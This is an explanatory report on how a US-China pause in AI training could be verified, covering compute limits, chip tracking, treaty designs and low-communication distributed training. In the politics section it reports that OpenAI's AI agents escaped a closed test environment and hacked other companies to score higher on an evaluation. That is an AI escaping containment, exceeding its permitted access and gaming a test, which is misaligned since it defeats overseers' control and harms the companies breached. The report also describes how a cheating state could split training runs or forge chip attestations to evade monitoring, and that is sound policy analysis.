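# Verifying a Pause in AI Training

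## What a training pause is and who would have to be convinced

A training pause is an agreement to stop training artificial intelligence models above a stated limit for a time, usually while people go on using the models that already exist. Most proposals describe a deal between the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. Neither government would stop on the other's word alone, so each would want continuing evidence that no company, ministry or army on the other side was secretly training a better model, and would have to supply the same evidence about itself. Much of the argument over whether a pause is possible is about whether anyone could produce that evidence.

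### How developers make a model and run it

The model behind a chatbot consists of an enormous list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to whatever the user types. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. It begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next fragment of a word in a vast body of text. After every batch of text, the developer adjusts the weights slightly so that the predictions for that batch would have been better. Pre-training the largest models takes many thousands of chips weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results.

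Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training is everything developers then do to the weights to make the model useful. They may train it on examples of good answers. They also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task (such as repairing a faulty program), a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can keep doing this long after pre-training ends, so a pause that covered only pre-training would still allow a good deal of progress.

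Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and each question from a user takes a little more computation. A treaty could easily define training and inference as separate activities, but most chips that run AI models can also train them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI development halted, notes in the *Summary* of its technical paper on verifying AI agreements. Reinforcement learning blurs the line further, because the model has to produce its attempts by inference before they can be scored. A pause that lets existing models run therefore leaves data centres open and full of working chips, whose owners will say they are using them only to answer customers' questions.

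### Measuring computation

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and a chip's speed is the number it can do per second. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The H100 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and it performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.

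Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100-equivalents and runs them for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. At full speed they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and if they reach 40 per cent of full speed, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would reach that total in ten days, and 1,000 chips would take 1,000 days, or close to three years. An inspector therefore can't work out how large a secret facility to look for from a ceiling on total FLOP alone. A cheat with few chips can compensate by running them for longer, within a limit that depends on how long the pause lasts.

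### Why chips and not ideas

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, and almost every proposal for checking a pause focuses on computing power, mostly because chips are physical objects. An inspector can count them, a supplier can refuse to deliver them, and a large collection of them needs a big building with a heavy supply of electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, adds that very few firms make the most advanced chips, and that the computation used for leading models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so a developer without chips soon falls behind. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm's code in seconds, and researchers who change employers take their ideas with them.

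Examining the models themselves would be simpler, but the UN board says interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is not yet good enough to let one party verify a model's inner workings for another. The board thinks the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and inference are much closer to being checkable.

The argument for chips thus rests partly on the lack of anything better. Its weakness is that governments worry about capability, and computation is only a proxy for it, which MIRI judges useful but imperfect. When researchers find a more efficient training method, the same chips produce a more capable model, and a limit set in FLOP starts to allow models that its drafters meant to prevent.

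### Verification, enforcement and the assumed cheat

Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules. The party that must show its compliance is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. Under a US-China pause, each government would be both. Enforcement is the response to a breach, which could be sanctions, an end to chip sales, a resumption of training by the injured side, or something more violent. The two need separate treatment because even perfect detection achieves little if nobody will act on it, and penalties are unlikely to deter a government that doesn't expect to be caught. Chips connect the two because they are physical goods that a supplier can withhold from a country that breaks its word.

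Governments already have some power of this kind over domestic companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. Those measures restricted who could use the models but did not stop the companies from training new ones. They also worked on companies with a strong interest in obeying the law. MIRI notes that domestic companies are usually less adversarial than foreign states, so a national regulator would not need some of the tools that an international agreement needs.

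A pause between great powers has to withstand a different opponent, a well-funded state that wants to cheat without being caught. Its engineers can open a chip, extract the secret key that signs the chip's reports, and use the key to report a false location. MIRI says that current chip security does not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. The UN board thinks confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner, is also unlikely to hold against every state. The state can also send its developers to rent computing power in a third country, and it writes its own customs and electricity records. Its wish to stay hidden restrains it, because an open breach would free the other side to respond.

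Such a system must therefore convince officials and intelligence analysts whose job is to assume that the rival is lying. A demonstration that satisfies an academic conference or a company's customers may not convince them.

Even an honest prover wants to keep its training methods, its weights and its military uses of AI secret from foreign inspectors. The UN board calls this the tradeoff between transparency and security. One hope is to avoid it with hardware that can attest to what a chip has been doing without revealing anything else. Expert estimates of what that would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Because the estimates vary so widely, a treaty should not rely on the optimistic ones.

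Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reject the premise. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. They would let each country's inspectors into the other's AI companies, with access to the premises, staff, internal messages and logs of computing jobs. They are not very worried about losing secrecy, because they think a determined state can already steal most of these secrets. If they are right, the tools exist and political will is missing. Their proposal is strongest for known laboratories. Inspectors cannot be stationed at an undisclosed site, so for that case they too fall back on counting chips.

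### The politics up to December 2026

The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. The signatories had wanted the pause to be verifiable but had not worked out how to verify one.

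On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole field, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported that it had 1,224 signatures after a day and that OpenAI and Anthropic had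 both endorsed it. By one tally in the same post, nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind.

By September some of their employers wanted more than tools. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They mostly endorsed slowing progress rather than halting it. Amodei did set out a range of possible international agreements, from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses to a full pacing or pause, in which governments would substantially limit the overall rate of development. He called that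 last option the hardest, according to DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*.

Amodei also wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pass them. In September, President Donald Trump put that lead at a year or more. If both are right, the United States could slow down by some months on its own, but a longer slowdown would require Chinese restraint that Washington could verify. David Sacks, a former Trump official, thought even a slowdown of some months was a bad idea. He dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was either an attempt to have regulation written in their favour or an election-season trick.

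Neither government welcomed the appeal. Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September. The same day, China's foreign ministry accused the American executives of spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which drew on Washington Post reporting. Chinese state media described the proposal as a quiet cold war meant to hold Chinese AI back, and the minister of state security complained of countries that restrict others' access to advanced technology in the name of national security. This suspicion matters for verification because a government that already sees chip controls as an attempt to contain it will see a proposal to count its chips in much the same way.

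When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, they agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. But Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and said of sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Verification requires both sides to open up somewhat, and the side that believes it is ahead has the most to lose by doing so.

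The two met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers the latest result of the talks. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It was still unclear whether the incident channel worked, and a week earlier VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) had pointed out that Bessent's remarks on the plan did not settle this.

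None of these commitments limits what either country may train. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published before the Shenzhen meeting, Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan said an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. As of early December, the two presidents were due to meet once more that year, at the G20 summit in Florida.

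## Why a pause raises so many verification problems

Suppose the United States and China signed a pause, and a year later Beijing told Washington it had stopped training. American officials could not check that statement directly, because no instrument can detect whether a country is training an AI model. They would have to break the statement into smaller claims about chips, buildings and people, and look for evidence on each.

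### What "we have stopped training" claims

1. The country has declared every AI chip it already has. Inspectors can watch only the chips they know about. If thousands more are running in a warehouse somewhere, good behaviour at the declared sites proves very little.

2. No new chips are escaping. Factories go on making chips during a pause, since customers still want the services that the pause permits. Even a perfect count on the first day goes out of date once a shipment disappears between the factory and the data centre.

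3. The declared chips are not training. An inspector who knows where a chip is still doesn't know whether it is training a model or running one.

4. Small or scattered clusters are not training a model together. Agreements usually exempt groups of chips that seem too small to matter, but low-communication training lets separate groups work on one model while exchanging little data. Companies that face no restrictions train in a few large data centres. A government evading a ban has every reason to scatter the work, and so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

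5. Nobody is carrying on the banned research. A ban on large training runs doesn't strictly require a ban on research, but without one, better algorithms would slowly erode it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt has to cover computing power, algorithms and data together, or progress in one will undo the limits on another.

6. If any of this stopped being true, the other side would notice in time to respond. A pause leaves both countries with the means to start training again. It may even leave them with more, since the stock of chips can keep growing while everyone complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that a cheat who starts late in such a pause therefore needs less time to reach the frozen frontier than one who starts early.

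These claims depend on one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the rule that somebody must control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. Inspectors therefore have to find hidden chips, keep new chips from escaping monitoring, and prevent the misuse of monitored chips. If they track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. If some new chips escape, they have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight published proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to monitored chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training gets cheaper, so the field may have focused on the wrong part of the problem.

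### Proving that something is not there

Nearly all of these claims are negative, meaning they say that something does not exist or is not happening. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* why such claims are hard to prove. A government can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as governments have proved they have nuclear weapons by detonating one, but it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks a capability. If China opened a hundred data centres to American inspectors, they might learn a great deal about those sites without learning whether there was another. An honest government would look nearly the same to inspectors as a dishonest one, since both would show them compliant sites and say there were no others.

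To verify that a country is not doing forbidden training, inspectors begin with what it has declared, because they can test a specific statement about a specific building. They also look for omissions and contradictions in the declarations. Harack and colleagues add that computing power is finite, so the more of it a country can account for, the less it can have used for anything forbidden. Inspectors can therefore do part of the verification by adding up the computing power the country has accounted for.

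Inspectors would have to account for nearly all the computation, though. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100-equivalents did about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If inspectors confirm that 95 per cent of this work was answering customers, up to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP remains unexplained. That is enough for a violation if the agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for just over 97 per cent of the work. With a million chips over the same period, they would have to account for 99.97 per cent, assuming that the owner could pool the leftover time into a single run. This calculation also leaves out any hidden chips.

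None of this amounts to proof, which arms control has never had. Harack and colleagues recall that George Shultz, then US secretary of state, testified in 1988 on the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He backed the treaty anyway, because he judged that its successive layers of checks were good enough. How good the checks must be depends on how much damage a cheat could do before anyone noticed. The claim that cheating would be noticed in time therefore differs from the others, because it is a forecast of the verifier's own speed and the prover can do little to establish it.

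### Is a pause the right case to study first?

The main argument for studying pauses before milder agreements is the length of the list, since a narrower agreement usually needs only some of the claims. If two countries agreed only to register their large training runs, they would have to count chips and check what the chips were doing, but they could ignore most research. A method that works for a pause should therefore work for many narrower agreements, while a method designed for a narrower agreement may be useless for a pause. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they describe would first need years of research and development, which is another reason to start with work that will be useful under whatever agreement governments choose.

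People can accept this argument about where to direct research without wanting a pause. Scher and Thiergart organised their survey around three goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run, and verifying that tests of a model are authentic. They chose these goals mainly to show the range of available methods, rather than as the best policies. They suggest that, ideally, countries might allow dangerous development only after an international body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They used limits on the size of training runs as a stand-in because AI safety science was too immature for anyone to say what an adequate safety case would contain.

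One weakness of the argument is that a stricter ban would be easier to verify. Under an agreement to shut down every AI data centre, an inspector would only have to confirm that the power was off and stayed off. Nobody would need to tell training from inference, and the party being inspected would reveal few secrets, since nothing would be running. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the fallback that stays reliable when every other check leaves doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

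Under a more drastic agreement, somebody would still have to look for hidden chips, watch the factories or close them, and raise the alarm in time. But the questions about what declared chips are doing would mostly disappear, and researchers without chips could run few experiments. Such an agreement would be easier to check in this respect, because much of the long list of verification problems comes from the activities that a pause permits and not only from the ban on training.

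Governments have reasons to choose a pause in training over a full shutdown, even though a pause is harder to verify. Switching off existing models would take away services that people and companies already rely on, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that letting permitted work continue would make an agreement easier to adopt. A shutdown would also stop much of the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for. In Gan's economic model of a pause, a year of such research at the normal rate cuts the risk of catastrophe at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. That figure comes from an invented scenario and does not estimate real risk, but it illustrates what advocates hope to gain.

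Safety research also makes a pause harder to verify, because some of it involves training. For example, researchers may deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they can study it under controlled conditions. If the pause allowed such work, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted training as well as from inference.

Even a pause that allows all this is not the hardest case for every verification problem. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on a monitoring system for data centres, assumes that the most difficult breach to catch is someone running an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. It argues that a system that could catch this could also catch covert training. If so, engineers should design for rules about use, and the same system could monitor declared chips under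 a pause with almost no extra work, though it would not help with undeclared chips.

Rules about weapons look even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons they expect only limited verification even then, because the devices move around and armies won't let foreigners examine them. A pause also has little need for the authentic testing of models, one of Scher and Thiergart's goals. A pause raises more kinds of verification problem at once than most narrower agreements do, but solving its problems wouldn't necessarily solve those of every other agreement.

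### Two designs

Two proposals show how the pieces might fit together. One is a draft treaty from MIRI, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would soon halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

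The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council and could later add other powerful states to it. A technical body would coordinate the checks. Training runs above a ceiling would be illegal, somewhat smaller runs would need approval and monitoring, and the smallest would need neither. People could keep using today's AI. Countries would find their existing AI chips, move them into facilities that inspectors can monitor, and track new ones from the factory. If the checks could not give enough assurance about a group of chips, their owners would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

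The draft also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It provides for export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out or cheat and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk on an earlier version, Scher (2025) thought inspectors could find large data centres and track new chips. He was unsure about smaller data centres, called the technology for monitoring chip use early-stage, and said that verifying a research ban looked pretty hard. He found it acceptable to let people run existing models because, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous one. If somebody had, he said, the treaty would have to draw its line elsewhere. The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 suggest that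 officials no longer assume that existing models are not dangerous.

The other design is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029 and keep building better models for several years under joint supervision. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, outlines the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and then move almost all of them into licensed data centres called whitesites, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's sites. Companies keep training there, under a capability limit that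 both countries raise together.

During the pause, vast numbers of copies of the best permitted models would work on making more advanced AI safe. This would keep both the chips and the auditors extremely busy. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing, and there would be no single global regulator. The monitoring hardware might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

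The planners estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and they assume that a cheat would put the remaining 1.5 per cent to the worst possible use. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the scenario has an end date. Alexander gives two others: arms agreements tend to lapse, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, did in 2026, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too small to find.

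Verifiers would have different jobs under the two designs. MIRI's would require them to establish that certain research has stopped, which is an especially hard kind of negative to prove. Plan A would make the leading laboratories open their research to outsiders, so rivals could read what they were doing, although a secret laboratory would still publish nothing. Plan A would also let the world's stock of chips grow enormously. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, compares these chips to dry tinder because their owners could quickly redirect them to a race if the deal collapsed. In its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project concedes that a version that restrained AI mainly by limiting chips would be easier to enforce.

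Plan A also has a practical advantage for verification, because its inspectors would have six years of experience with a milder agreement before they had to police a pause. MIRI's draft would also be phased in, but it calls for a halt as soon as possible because nobody knows how close the danger is.

### Ending a pause, and leaving it

In March 2026, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, put a set of questions to supporters of a pause, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *A bilateral AI pause?*. He first asked what would have to be true for a US-China pause to end, who would decide that it was true, and what would happen if only one side thought so. Plan A's researchers are supposed to continue until they are very certain that AI systems will do what people intend. Under MIRI's draft, the pause would last until development can go ahead without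 catastrophic risk. An inspector could not measure either condition directly. MIRI's draft leaves the decisions to a council whose first two members are the United States and China, and they could disagree in the way Ball describes. If one government concluded that the condition had been met and resumed training, the other would see a breach, and even perfect monitoring of every chip would not settle which was right.

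Ball also asks whether governments would need capital controls to stop investors from responding to a pause by funding chip factories, data centres and laboratories in third countries. Chip tracking would partly prevent this. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that refuses by default to let chips or chip-making machines go to places outside its control, so investors there would have little to buy. Ball's other question is whether the agreement would have to be global. Both designs begin with two countries and then bring in others, which is a partial concession that it would. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-China agreement without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

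Researchers are a harder case than investors, because they can take a training method abroad in their heads. Ball asks whether the United States would have to revoke the passports of its AI researchers and chip engineers, and how supporters of a pause would justify measures common in autocracies. Supporters can reply that a researcher abroad still needs chips, so a country that controls chips can let people travel freely. That reply gets weaker each time somebody finds a way to train a capable model with fewer chips.

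## Defining the banned training and the chips that are covered

No one can tell whether a government has broken a pause unless the agreement defines a breach. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but they chose to limit computation because no one can confidently predict a new model's capabilities. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities miss any danger the testers did not think of. They would still use broad tests to revise the computation limit as algorithms improve.

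A rule about computation needs two thresholds. The first is the total FLOP that a developer may use in a single training run, which is what the agreement mainly aims to limit. The second is the computing capacity, in FLOP per second, above which a site's owner must register it. Inspectors can calculate a site's capacity from a list of its chips before any training happens, but to determine the size of a run they have to find out what the chips did.

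### What counts as a training run

MIRI's draft treaty defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights through learning or search. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. It excludes writing better prompts and running a model for longer on each question, because neither changes the weights. However, developers can often use extra inference instead of extra training.

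Because reinforcement learning involves so much inference, an operator could log part of a training run as ordinary use. The draft counts the operations in the whole process, so this inference should count too, but a final text ought to include it explicitly.

An H100 is usually rated by its speed on 16-bit numbers, but it does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of training. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so operations on shorter numbers count in full.

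A company that is barred from training a new model will try to improve an old one. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and bans it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they might be able to stop people from changing them substantially. Since the limit applies to each run, inspectors also need a rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. Otherwise a developer could stop at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, save the model and continue in a new run.

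The draft requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer must submit the code, the data and a FLOP estimate in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The coalition's technical body may also exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ban threshold, but inspectors then have to distinguish each exempt activity from a violation. The draft makes their work easier by treating unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

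### How high to set the limit

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed specify thresholds: the MIRI draft, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025). Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling but do not argue for that exact figure.

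| Proposal | Banned run (FLOP) | Run needing permission (FLOP) | Post-training | Capacity of a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | above 10^24 | above 10^22 | banned above 10^23 FLOP | registration above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | above 10^25 | not specified | not specified | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | above 10^27 | above 10^25 | licence for changes that increase capability | licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100-equivalents), ban above 10^19 (10,000) |
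| Aguirre | above 10^27 | above 10^25 | not specified | licence above 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100-equivalents), ban above 10^20 (100,000) |

The compute limits in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Existing laws have thresholds between those limits, but they only impose duties on developers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, which requires safety evaluations above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, which requires transparency and incident reports above 10^26. These laws cover more models every year as training runs grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded in 2025 that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of qualifying models or keep raising their thresholds. Under a pause, by contrast, better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit.

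Developers publish few figures on the size of their training runs, but estimates from late 2025 put the largest at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs kept doubling every six months, as the UN board says they had for a decade, a frontier run in late 2026 would take about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would therefore stop development near its present level, while MIRI's limit is about 2,000 times below that level.

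Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they did not expect models trained below it to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. Nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art at the time. They point out that arms agreements have often set limits below what countries already had. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships.

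The main argument for a looser limit is that inspectors are more likely to find the larger groups of chips needed to break it. Running at half its peak speed for two years, one H100 performs about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. In that time, a cheat would need about 32 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP, 320 to reach 10^25, and 32,000 to reach 10^27. Four servers can hold 32 H100s, while 32,000 would draw more than 30 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. A looser limit would also affect far fewer companies and universities.

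But a strict limit does not make large secret projects harder to find. An inspector who could detect 32,000 chips under a limit of 10^27 could also detect them under a limit of 10^24. The strict limit also bans small training runs, which inspectors will probably miss. With today's algorithms these would be the least dangerous breaches, though each side would know that the other could be committing them. The better objection to 10^24 is that a rule people can break in a back room may discredit the whole agreement.

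### From the run to the site

The two kinds of limit are connected by the time a cheat is willing to wait:

time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of full speed achieved).

Take 16 H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, running at half their peak speed. Together they perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. To reach 10^24 FLOP they need

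10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

With 8-bit numbers, the wait falls to two years. Scher and colleagues use this figure and call the wait somewhat impractical. The same chips reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a week or two, so the owner of an unregistered group could easily do a training run that should have had inspectors present.

A late-2026 frontier run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would take those 16 chips nearly 8,000 years with 16-bit numbers. The registration limit would be absurdly low if the ban were set near the frontier, but it has to be this low because the ban is set far below it. The same arithmetic shows how well the thresholds in the other proposals fit together. A cluster just below the threshold for Aguirre's licence would need about eight months at half speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, the size at which the run itself needs a licence. A cluster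 just below the capacity threshold in *A Narrow Path*, which is ten times lower, would need more than six years to reach the same total.

Would anybody wait two years for a model? In today's market it would be foolish. A developer who starts later, with better chips, better software and more money, overtakes one who started early with less. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing,

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

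where the three terms are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates T comes to about four and a half months. Rahman then supposes that a pause has slowed hardware progress to 6 per cent a year, software to 50 per cent and spending to 3 per cent, and T rises to 740 days. The pause itself would make slow training worthwhile, so drafters should not take comfort from how impatient developers are now.

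### Which chips, and when they form a cluster

There is no sharp distinction between AI chips and other advanced chips. A graphics card made for games can also train models, only more slowly. MIRI's draft therefore requires owners to register any group of chips that could be configured to train or run AI and whose combined capacity is above the threshold. A gaming café whose machines each had a card with a third of an H100's capacity would become a covered cluster at its 49th machine. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis and leave open whether they could be used for a violation.

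The draft measures capacity by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 therefore scores the same whether it does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones. This keeps the register simple because owners don't have to say which format their chips will use. But it also means that the time 16 registered H100 equivalents need to approach the limit on a run depends on the format, at four years with 16-bit operations and two with 8-bit.

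Its original version defined a covered cluster as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity that were in the same place, were in separate machines with more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between them, or were networked to work on something together, however slow the connection. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would qualify. It also forbade owners to split up a covered cluster to escape registration, or to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

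Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues wanted a threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident but that would still make it hard to combine many small clusters for a forbidden training run. They underestimated how much easier it had already become to combine clusters this way.

### Training in many places at once

Under the draft, training a model across two unregistered groups of chips already breaks the rules, but the violation is hard to prove. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a hypothetical evader who collects thousands of chips and keeps them in groups below the reporting threshold. If inspectors find one group, its operator denies doing anything prohibited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same tactic with rented chips, in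 which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, a developer spreads the work over several clusters, while in decentralised training a community contributes the chips. A state cheating on a pause would presumably choose distributed training, since publicly recruiting volunteers could expose it, but both arrangements depend on the same technical advances.

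Ordinary large-scale training spreads the work across many groups of chips, which may each hold a copy of the model. Each group uses its own share of the text to calculate how the weights should change, and the groups average their results before the next step. Because they do this at every step, data centres use connections of 400 gigabits per second or more. In 2023 Google researchers introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each group takes a number of steps alone before sending out the total change in its weights. The groups average those changes and continue from the result. If they exchange results every 20 steps, they send about a twentieth as much data as in ordinary training.

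Later versions also send the weights in portions while the chips keep working, and use fewer bits for each number. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the combined saving at about 100-fold over the ordinary method. Other researchers compress the changes to the weights instead. For a model with 160 billion weights held as 16-bit numbers, a full set of changes is about 2.6 trillion bits and would take seven hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Compressed 150-fold, it takes about three minutes. The chips barely have to wait if their next round of steps takes longer than that.

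The largest published run based on DiLoCo is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights trained over the internet by participants who did not have to trust one another. According to Rahman, its chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, and it matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model, with much less training text. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 0.1 per cent of the largest runs estimated in late 2025 and roughly 0.02 per cent of a run of 2 × 10^27, but almost half of MIRI's limit. Low-communication training is therefore an immediate threat to a pause at 10^24 FLOP, though it is still far from the scale needed to break one at 10^27.

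### The simulation, and a limit on memory

To find out how much further an evader could get, Rahman built a simulator from the results of published experiments. It gives the evader a connection of 100 megabits per second, at most 16 H100-equivalents at each site and up to 740 days. It then multiplies the computation the chips perform by an efficiency factor,

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

The first term covers the loss from exchanging results less often, usually 2 to 10 per cent. The second covers the loss from compression, about 1 per cent. The third covers the largest loss and ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 across the cases. Copies trained on different text drift apart, and averaging many of them can produce a worse model than you would expect from any single copy. The last term applies only if the evader splits one copy of the model between sites.

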